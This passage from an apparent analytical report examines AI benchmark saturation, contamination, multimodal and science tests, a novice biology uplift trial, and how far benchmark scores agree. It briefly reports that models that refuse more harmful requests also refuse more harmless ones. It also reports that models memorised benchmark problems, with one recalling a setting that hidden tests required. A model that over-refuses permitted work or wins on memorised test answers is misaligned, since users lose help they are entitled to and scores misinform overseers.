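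The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate chance error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which would treat MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions as about 110. For the 2.3-point spread among MMLU-Pro's top eight models, the formula gives a saturation index of about 0.7 with 110 questions but almost 0 with 12,032. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five ranging from very low to very high.

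The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Five leading models clustered around 40% would produce a high value, even though the test would still have plenty of room for improvement. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can end it. Fewer than 29 benchmarks may therefore have leading models near the ceiling.

### Measuring models after saturation

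A transcript, the full record of how a model reached its answer, contains more information than a mark of right or wrong. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts can still distinguish between models that have the same score. The experiment simulates saturation with old data. It groups models by the half-year of their release and treats a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year all answered it correctly. The task is to predict a newer model's ability on the harder questions using only transcripts of its correct answers to the saturated ones.

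The best method asked a language model to compare two transcripts at a time. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones had 5.3 times the squared error of this method. That baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average older model, but three other methods, including one that scored transcripts one at a time, did not beat it reliably.

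Comparing transcripts worked less well in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A measure of progress is most useful when the way models work changes suddenly, as it did then. The error also roughly tripled in coding and science when the transcripts left out the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold.

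### Different benchmarks over the same period

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores on different benchmarks can rise at very different speeds over overlapping periods, and changes to the tests often account for part of the rise.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 48 private problems at first, 41 after corrections |
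| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | Best reported scores |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Standard harness for both |

The FrontierMath figures come from several set-ups. Grok 4's score of 2% includes eight problems on which technical errors interrupted the model. In November 2025 Epoch AI made the limit on how much text a model could read and write ten times higher, because models were reaching it more often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the original problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected ones in June 2026. The 98% for Astra is OpenAI's own figure for its model, reported in *GPT-6 Astra*.

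Models clearly improved a great deal on these problems, but a line through the scores would also reflect a larger allowance and a corrected test. The small number of problems makes scores near the ceiling more uncertain. A score of 98% means 40 of the 41 private problems were solved, and one more mistake would have lowered the logit by 0.7.

Over the same months, from mid-2025 to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points, or 0.35 plain logits, compared with a rise of about 2.4 logits from Grok 4 to Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath. Errors in both tests and the change in text limit make the exact ratio unreliable. Epoch AI's own SWE-bench results also have a break in February 2026, when it upgraded the tools and limits it gave models. Scores improved significantly, and its default chart now leaves out the older results.

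Whether ARC-AGI-3 looks saturated depends on the harness. Astra scored close to the ceiling with one harness and less than two-thirds of the maximum with the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra came last among the models listed in OpenAI's tables, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, points out. A model can therefore be near the ceiling of one difficult test and behind its competitors on another, although this ranking does not show how fast scores on the exam were rising.

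A test can also stay useful through a major change in technique. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a podcast from May 2026, one speaker noted that GPQA dates from late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and was not saturated until about two years later. He credited the effort put into it by many experts, who checked each other's questions. FrontierMath Tier 4 also relied on experts, but scores on it rose from 2% to 98% in about 14 months.

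### Training on test material and targeting a benchmark

Contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can solve 70% of the rest, it scores 76% instead of 70%. On the example test with a slope of 0.2, those six extra points look like a gain of 1.5 units of ability.

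SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination, because its problems and solutions come from public software projects that AI developers use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs of it, over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and the original fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and that the software's developers had added in a later version.

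OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much of the recent rise came from memory. Models can also find answers during a test, so Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history of each software project, which would contain the human solution.

A developer can target a benchmark without having the model memorise it, by training on large amounts of material that resembles the test but includes none of its questions. The model then gets better at that type of question and may do just as well on newly written ones. New questions of the same type can therefore reveal memorised answers but not targeting. Targeting shows up only when the gain fails to carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI advises particular caution with MATH Level 5 because many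 models have had extra training on mathematics that may overlap with it.

Keeping questions private makes them harder to memorise, but developers can still train models on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private, too few to be conclusive. FrontierMath allows a more direct check, because OpenAI funded it and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI could not see. It therefore solved 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the others. Eight solved problems is a small sample, but the result gives no sign that access helped.

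OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. According to noze, Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Descriptions of these vulnerabilities are often public, so Astra may have learned about them in training. The rebuilt version could also be harder, and the drop alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

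## Images, video and scientific work that a text question test misses

A test measures only the abilities its questions require, even if its answer key is perfect and scores have plenty of room to rise. MMLU-Pro contains no pictures or video, and none of its questions resembles a research project. Other benchmarks now cover these areas, and researchers can use them to check the fourth premise of the argument from one trend, that abilities outside the test improve along with those inside it.

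### Exam questions with pictures

MMMU-Pro is the closest visual counterpart to MMLU-Pro. It has 1,730 college-level questions in 30 subjects, and each question comes with a chart, diagram, map or other image. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it from an older test, MMMU, after finding that models could answer some of its questions without the images. For example, one question showed a cartoon and asked which group gave the strongest support to the Grange, an American farmers' movement. Llama 3 70B, which cannot process images, correctly chose Western farmers because the question could be answered from historical knowledge alone.

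To remove such questions, Yue and colleagues had four models attempt each question ten times without its images. They counted a question as answerable by a model if the model got it right more than five times, and they discarded every question that at least three models could answer. They then raised the number of options from four to ten. They also made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photograph, so that the model has to read the question from an image. The official score is the average of the scores on the two versions.

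In 2024, GPT-4o scored 54.0% on the typed version and 49.7% on the photographed one. Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score between 73.0% and 85.4%, based on people's results on MMMU, without testing anyone on the new version.

The two versions show how far apart models can be on a visual task when they are close on an easier one:

| Model | Typed question with image | Photographed question |
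|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 35.9% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.1% | 27.0% |

VILA scored slightly higher than Qwen2-VL when the questions were typed, but 13 points lower, and barely above chance, when they were photographed. The subject matter was identical, so a difference in academic knowledge cannot explain the change. Part of VILA's shortfall may come from giving answers in the wrong format, a problem Yue and colleagues suspected when step-by-step prompts lowered its scores.

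Differences this wide have disappeared among today's leading models. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* page lists 93 results on an easier version with four options. Claude Fable 5.1, which also has Vals AI's best MMLU-Pro score, leads with 90.64%, and the top ten results are within 2.5 points of one another. Vals AI considers the test saturated and no longer runs it on new models. On the version with ten options, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89%, according to the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models independently.

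Some low scores on Vals AI's list are more likely due to technical faults than to weak vision. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, below the 25% that guessing would earn, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Grok 4.5 scored 61.79%, 21 points below the earlier Grok 4.3, and took almost 12 minutes per question.

### Video, simple physics and laboratory images

VideoMME consists of multiple-choice questions about video clips, so a model may have to connect events from different moments. Each of the 100 problems in the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT) is a still image of a ball, several ramps and three buckets, and the model has to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. Epoch AI's *VPCT* page reports that three volunteers all scored 100%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Small differences between models mean little on this test, because some scores come from a single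 run, and a score of 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of 5 points.

Doing well on one visual test does not guarantee doing well on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that Claude models were relatively weak on VideoMME and VPCT in data from 2025, yet a Claude model now leads Vals AI's ranking for exam questions with pictures. Anthropic may have improved its models' vision since then, or the exam questions may depend more on academic knowledge than on vision.

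*QuantiPhy*, a Stanford benchmark, is meant to separate vision from knowledge by asking models for numerical estimates of the size, speed or acceleration of moving objects they are shown. Ehsan Adeli, the senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *AI can't do physics well and that's a roadblock to autonomy* that models seemed to rely on memorised facts instead of working out the answer from what they were shown. A model that does this might give the typical speed of a car in a city, which would be roughly right for many clips but badly wrong for an unusual one.

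VIALS, a recent benchmark, tests models on images that scientists interpret at work. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues collected 161 tasks from the life sciences, with images such as microscope pictures, molecular structures and gels showing bands of separated DNA or proteins. They avoided the polished figures found in textbooks and published papers. Leading models that could describe ordinary photographs fluently failed to interpret these images accurately. Lau and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in both specialist knowledge and visual reasoning.

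VIALS therefore shows that a score near 90% on college questions with pictures does not mean a model can read images from a working laboratory. But it does not refute the fourth premise, because poor results from one generation of models do not show whether newer models are improving.

### Recalling facts

Scientific ability includes recalling facts, solving problems with known answers, writing research code or long derivations, and carrying out research. Success in one of these is weak evidence of success in the others.

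AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in science and other fields. Its current version has 3,000 questions without answer options. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it did not get right.

 

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 54 correctly and about 40 incorrectly, and declined about six. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower accuracy, 43%, but also a lower hallucination rate, 58%.

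Hallucination rate and accuracy can also change at different speeds. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly. MMLU-Pro would miss most of this improvement because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer.

### Solving closed expert problems

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, of which 272 include an image. The questions are split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. The model being tested must write its own answer instead of choosing an option, and a language model checks whether it matches the stored answer.

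GPT-6 Astra has the best score on GPQA Diamond, 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. Experts with PhDs scored 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. But results on longer scientific tasks suggest that models are not yet far better researchers than the experts they outscored, so answering such questions is not a good substitute for doing research.

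### Writing research code and long derivations

SciCode tests whether models can turn scientific knowledge into working programs. Scientists wrote its problems and divided them into subproblems, 288 of which make up the test set. For each subproblem, the model writes Python code that must pass a set of test cases. In 2024 the best model on SciCode's leaderboard, o1-preview, solved 28.5% of the subproblems and 7.7% of the full problems.

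By 2026 the leading models had reached about 60% of the subproblems and seemed to have stopped improving. Hu and Deng (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, trace this plateau to errors in the benchmark. They corrected every error they could confirm and retested twelve leading models:

| Measure | Original SciCode | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Subproblems solved | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Full problems solved | 9–27% | 69–92% |

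The apparent lasting weakness in scientific coding was mostly due to errors in the test. About 78% of the errors that had lowered scores required specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect, so ordinary proofreading would have missed them. The corrected scores rest on a single audit, but Hu and Deng published a full record of their changes for others to check.

Full problems are harder than their separate parts because a model has to get every part right. If a problem has four parts and failures are independent, a model that solves 98% of the parts completes about 92% of the problems (0.98⁴), while one that solves 60% of the parts completes only 13%. A model can therefore do fairly well on separate questions but complete few long tasks.

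*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of longer reasoning in physics. Each of its 71 problems resembles a first research project for a graduate student. All are original and unpublished, to avoid contamination. The answers are arrays of numbers, formulas or Python functions, which are hard to guess but easy for a program to check. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem, according to Epoch AI.

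In CritPt's first months, the best score was Gemini 3 Pro's 9.1%, The Decoder reported. The best score is now Claude Fable 5.2's 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, which covers 70 of the original problems. Models in these tests work without an agent harness. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* is a harness that assigns the work to several specialised agents, which criticise one another's results. It raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4%. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect the set-up as well as the models' knowledge of physics.

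CritPt is harder than GPQA Diamond, so even a model with a single scientific ability would score lower on it. A score of 35.7% on CritPt and 96.3% on GPQA Diamond therefore does not prove that two abilities have diverged. Evidence of divergence would have to come from models improving at different rates on the two tests or ranking in a different order.

### Doing research

Reproducing a published result is closer to research than solving a set problem is. *PRBench* (2026) contains 30 expert-chosen reproduction tasks from 11 fields of physics. An agent has to understand the method in a paper and reproduce its results from start to finish.

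The post *AI is bad at physics* discusses a preprint from Peking University in which agents tried to reproduce the numerical results of papers. The agents could easily answer questions about the papers' methods, but they did not fully reproduce the results of any paper. They repeatedly made small mistakes in data analysis and simulation that spoiled the final results. This is the clearest example of how answering questions well may not predict success at a related task.

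The score of zero may hide progress, because an all-or-nothing measure gives an agent that completes nearly every step correctly the same result as one that fails at the start. Results also vary between collections of tasks. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts leading agents above zero but below 20% on replicating whole papers. Neither result covers the later models that raised scores on CritPt. Replication also does not involve choosing a question worth studying, so success at it would not show that a model can do original research.

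### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks measure what models can do, but many decisions depend on how much models help people. For example, researchers and policymakers worry that models could help novices acquire dangerous biological skills, and much of the evidence comes from high scores on biology questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help novices in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

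Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

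The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

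Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval allows for a modest harm, no effect or a substantial benefit, but a very large benefit is unlikely. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

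The main result is weak evidence that models don't help, because the trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Models helped much more when the novices answered questions at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. Models did not help on a long-form virology test, however, where the group with them scored 53% and the group without them 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast between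 a threefold gain and a 1.4-fold gain is only suggestive.

The laboratory records suggest why good answers may not lead to practical success. Models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Novices may not have known enough to notice the mistakes or ask better questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a demonstration teaches manual technique better than text does. Participants who used models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

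High scores on biology questions were therefore a poor guide to how much the models of mid-2025 would help a novice in the laboratory. The trial compared people with and without models, not people with older and newer ones, so it does not show whether the benefit grows as scores rise. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final weeks and used no later models, so the results should not serve as an estimate of how much models can help novices now.

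### A lag or a lasting gap

Many gaps between text tests and other abilities have closed quickly, which supports the view that the other abilities just arrive later. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, a text test, and 64.0% on the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, which uses questions with images. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 92.4% and 90.6%. After correction for guessing, the gains are about 1.6 logits on text and 1.9 on images, so someone who followed only the text test would have had a roughly accurate impression of progress on the image test.

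A text test can also stop measuring progress as scores approach its ceiling. The best CritPt score has nearly quadrupled since late 2025, while MMLU-Pro scores have had little room left to rise. Much of the difference between the two trends may come from MMLU-Pro's ceiling rather than from models improving faster at long derivations than at academic knowledge.

The choice of benchmarks makes gaps look more permanent than they are. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that existing models already pass, so at any time the newest tests show models failing at something, whether or not older gaps are closing. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention.

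Tracking the delay over time would help to show whether visual scores only lag behind text scores or the gap is lasting. Researchers could set several levels on a text test and a visual test, based on the scores of students, graduates and experts, and record when models first reach each one. If models always reached the visual level about eight months later, that would be a lag. If the delay grew from eight months to 14 and then 20, or if visual scores stopped rising well below the ceiling, the gap would be lasting. Both tests would need to be unsaturated and free of major errors, since SciCode's faulty test cases produced a convincing but false plateau.

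A separate check would be to compare the image scores of models with equal text scores. If some developers' models remained weaker on images through several generations, text scores would not reflect that lasting difference, even if every developer's image scores were rising.

Freshly written tests could show whether a closed gap reflects broad improvement. If models improved on MMMU-Pro because their vision improved, newer models should also beat older ones on unfamiliar images such as those in VIALS. Gains from targeting exam questions with pictures might not carry over to those images. Epoch AI proposes a similar check with unusual benchmarks, but notes that outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

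The most direct evidence of how much models help people in practice would come from repeating the laboratory trial with several generations of models and considerably more participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

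## How far scores on different benchmarks agree

The third premise of the argument from one trend is that the ability a benchmark measures rises with other tested abilities. If models that do well on one test also do well on nearly all the others, one good test may be enough, and running the rest adds cost but little information. The main evidence for this view is that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly.

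### Correlations between pairs of benchmarks

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common, and found a median of 0.73. It also grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a difference Epoch AI calls modest. Squaring these medians gives the share of variation in one benchmark's ranks that the other's ranks account for. That share is 62% within a category and 46% between categories, which is a somewhat larger difference.

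Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found slightly closer agreement in July 2026 data from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. Across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings), the average rank correlation was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, which rates models by comparing their work on professional tasks. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. This is perhaps the best evidence for relying on one test, because the agreement extends beyond exam questions to tasks that resemble jobs.

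Agreement is weaker for some pairs. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. For eight benchmarks with enough models in common, the 28 pairwise correlations averaged 0.82. The lowest, 0.42, was between WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and MATH, which uses competition mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, MMLU-Pro correlated at only 0.04 with HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Krakauer suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge may be nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro dates from 2024, so the models with both scores may have been too similar in age and ability for either test to rank them reliably.

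Five shared models is also a very small sample. If two tests ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). A single correlation in Epoch AI's analysis can therefore be weak evidence that two tests agree, although the median of 105 pairs is more reliable.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

To judge whether tests are valid, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 checking that tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different abilities agree less (discriminant validity). Suppose two mathematics tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with a vocabulary test. This suggests that the mathematics tests share something that the vocabulary test lacks. If all three correlations were 0.8, the scores would give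 no reason to think so.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, from September 2026, applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers ran 53 models on at most 1,000 questions per benchmark. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared whole groups, because no single benchmark was validated well enough to serve as a standard. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which answer format had distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

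The capability benchmarks did well on the first check, because tests of the same concept agreed consistently, but failed the second, because tests of different concepts agreed just as much. Summarisation was the exception. Without it, the average correlation within a concept was the same as the average between concepts, to two decimal places. The result was nearly the same for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

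An analysis of answers to individual questions supported the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers withheld a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each model on each benchmark. Separate scores improved the predictions very little for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and slightly less than they did for two reasoning tests.

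This agreement supports using one test only to rank models, since a knowledge test and a reasoning test would give much the same order. But it also makes a rising score on a reasoning test weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved. All the benchmarks consist of single exchanges that a program or another model can score, so the results do not apply to agents that work over many steps.

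Among safety benchmarks, the average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 lower than among capability benchmarks, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that ranked high on one kind of test tended to rank low on the other (a correlation of −0.42). *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar result for manipulation. Zaman and colleagues tested six models in six environments, and the models' rankings in different environments had an average correlation of only 0.055. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for models' capabilities than for their behavior.

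Benchmarks can also agree because they are scored in similar ways. When the researchers compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by a language model. But the effects of format and concept are hard to separate, because the benchmarks judged by a language model mostly test refusal.

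Differences in scoring can also make similar tests rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two computer-security benchmarks that both include rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and identifying who carried out an attack (attribution). The benchmarks had different rules for extracting answers, recognising alternative names for attackers and awarding points. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same ten models, tau was 0.29 on severity and 0.24 on attribution. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order only 62% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

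Other tests of similar abilities do rank models similarly. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.85 between DROP and BBH, two tests that require complex reasoning, which means they put about 92% of model pairs in the same order.

### How a shared trend produces agreement

Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with scores from a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly, especially if they cover few models. For example, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

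The same effect appears among schoolchildren. When children of all ages are compared, taller children know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, height is a poor predictor of vocabulary.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each AI model's scores on two tests are

score on test 1 = T + e₁

score on test 2 = T + e₂

T is a trend that depends only on the model's release date and raises both scores equally. It has a variance of 9 across all the models. The other parts, e₁ and e₂, each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to T and to each other. Each score therefore has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The covariance of the scores, which is the average product of their distances from their means, is 9, because only T is common to both. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations:

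9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

Models released at the same time have the same T. They differ only in e₁ and e₂, which are unrelated, so the correlation between their scores on the two benchmarks is 0. e₁ and e₂ could be real and lasting differences, such as one developer's strength in coding and another's in law, rather than measurement errors.

If e₁ and e₂ follow a bell curve, the chance that the two tests agree on which of two models is better depends on how far apart the models are on the trend:

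| Difference in T | Chance that the newer model leads on one given test | Chance that both tests give the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same release date) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

Scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all the models, and one test is almost as good as two for comparing models released far apart in time. But among models released together, the ranking on one test doesn't help predict the ranking on the other.

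A high correlation across model generations does not prove that improving one ability improves another. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the agreement between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. The difference matters when predicting future progress from past correlations, because in the contingent world, abilities would stop rising together if developers stopped working on some of them.

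### How much of the agreement is shared trend

Real benchmark scores rise strongly over time. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Agreement between benchmarks is therefore more informative when measured on models from the same period than across all years. Krakauer calculated this same-period agreement for four tests (MMLU, HumanEval and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH).

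| Release period | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 |

Krakauer interprets the drop as the start of specialisation, when reasoning models improved more on some tests than on others. The last period includes only four models, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also come from saturation. When models score close together near a test's ceiling, small errors determine their order, and the correlation falls even if both tests measure the same ability.

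Other evidence suggests that the trend explains only part of the agreement. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 between five tests taken by 19 models, even after statistically removing the effect of release date. The results for capability benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also held within each half of its models.

However, models released at the same time can still differ in size, and the 53 models in that study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Very small models do worse than very large ones on almost every test, so size can make tests agree among models of the same age, just as release date does across generations. The study does not adjust for general ability. Its results show that release date does not fully explain the agreement, but they do not show that leading models of similar size would rank in the same order on different tests.

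### Ranking generations, choosing a model and measuring speed

The correlations support using one benchmark to roughly rank models from different generations. If a new model scores far above those of two years ago on a good test, it will probably beat them on most similar tests too. This is useful when older models have few scores in common, as in the study of 809 models that relied on MMLU-Pro. The prediction is less reliable for tests unlike those in the correlation studies, and for any test on which the older models scored near the maximum.

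One benchmark is a poor basis for choosing among current models. A buyer usually compares a few leading models released within months of one another, and benchmarks agree much less about such models than they do across generations. Zhu points out that when a leaderboard includes models released months apart, its ranking largely follows release date. Comparing models from a single release window avoids this.

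*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in longer conversations in European languages, gives an example of how much rankings of a few models can differ. For five models, it compares its own ranking with four others:

| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (people's votes on answers) | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
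| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

Five models are too few to establish how closely these tests agree in general. But a buyer who used BrowseComp to choose between any two of these five for conversations in several languages would, on average, have done no better than by tossing a coin. For that purpose, a test close to the intended work is a better guide than a popular one. The security benchmarks show that even a test on the right subject can mislead if its scoring rules don't suit the work.

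*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* summarises a study by Perlitz and colleagues (2025), which found that measured agreement between benchmarks also depends on whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top. A correlation over a full leaderboard can therefore overstate how well two tests agree about the few models a buyer is considering.

Correlations between benchmark scores do not measure the speed of progress, because they do not reflect the size of gains. Mertens and colleagues, for example, estimated faster technical progress on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. Combining such tests into one rate of progress requires deciding how much a gain on each should count, and a high correlation between them does not determine those weights.

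## Averages and weighted indices

The simplest composite is an average of a model's scores on several benchmarks. Building one takes five steps: choose the benchmarks, put their scores on a common scale, give each a weight, deal with missing scores, and add up the results. Each step involves a choice that can change which model ranks first.

### From several scores to one number

Choosing benchmarks is already a form of weighting, because every test left out gets a weight of zero. The remaining scores may be in different units. It makes no sense to average a percentage with an Elo rating or a time horizon in minutes, and even two tests scored in percentages can differ greatly in how widely they spread the models' scores.

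A common remedy is to divide each score by the standard deviation of all models' scores on that test. Full standardisation also subtracts the mean, but this shifts every model's score equally and doesn't change their ranking. Other composites convert scores to logits or express each score as a position within a fixed range.

Suppose model A scores 90 on one test and 40 on another, while model B scores 80 and 48. The tests have standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, respectively.

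| Method | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65 | 64 | A |
| Average after dividing by standard deviations | 6.25 | 6.80 | B |
| Average of logits | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 60.0 | 62.0 | B |

A's 10-point lead on the first test is half a standard deviation, and B's 8-point lead on the second is 1.6 standard deviations. Standardising divides scores on the first test by 20 and scores on the second by 5, so a point on the second counts four times as much. Equal weights on the standardised scores are therefore the same as weights of 20% and 80% on the original scores. Logits favour A because they stretch differences near the ceiling, where A has its lead, while the geometric mean favours B because it penalises uneven results.

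All four methods are reasonable, and the scores alone are not enough to choose between them. The order can change from one method to another only because the two tests produce different rankings. If A led on both, it would come first under every method in the table, whatever the weights.

Missing scores can distort an average more than the choice of scale does. If B had never taken the second test, the average of its available scores would be 80, 15 points ahead of A. This rule rewards developers who publish only their best results. Excluding models with missing scores avoids this but may leave few to compare, and predicting the missing scores assumes that past relations between tests still hold. Item response models are less affected by gaps because their estimates account for which tests each AI model took.

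### Defining an ability or estimating one

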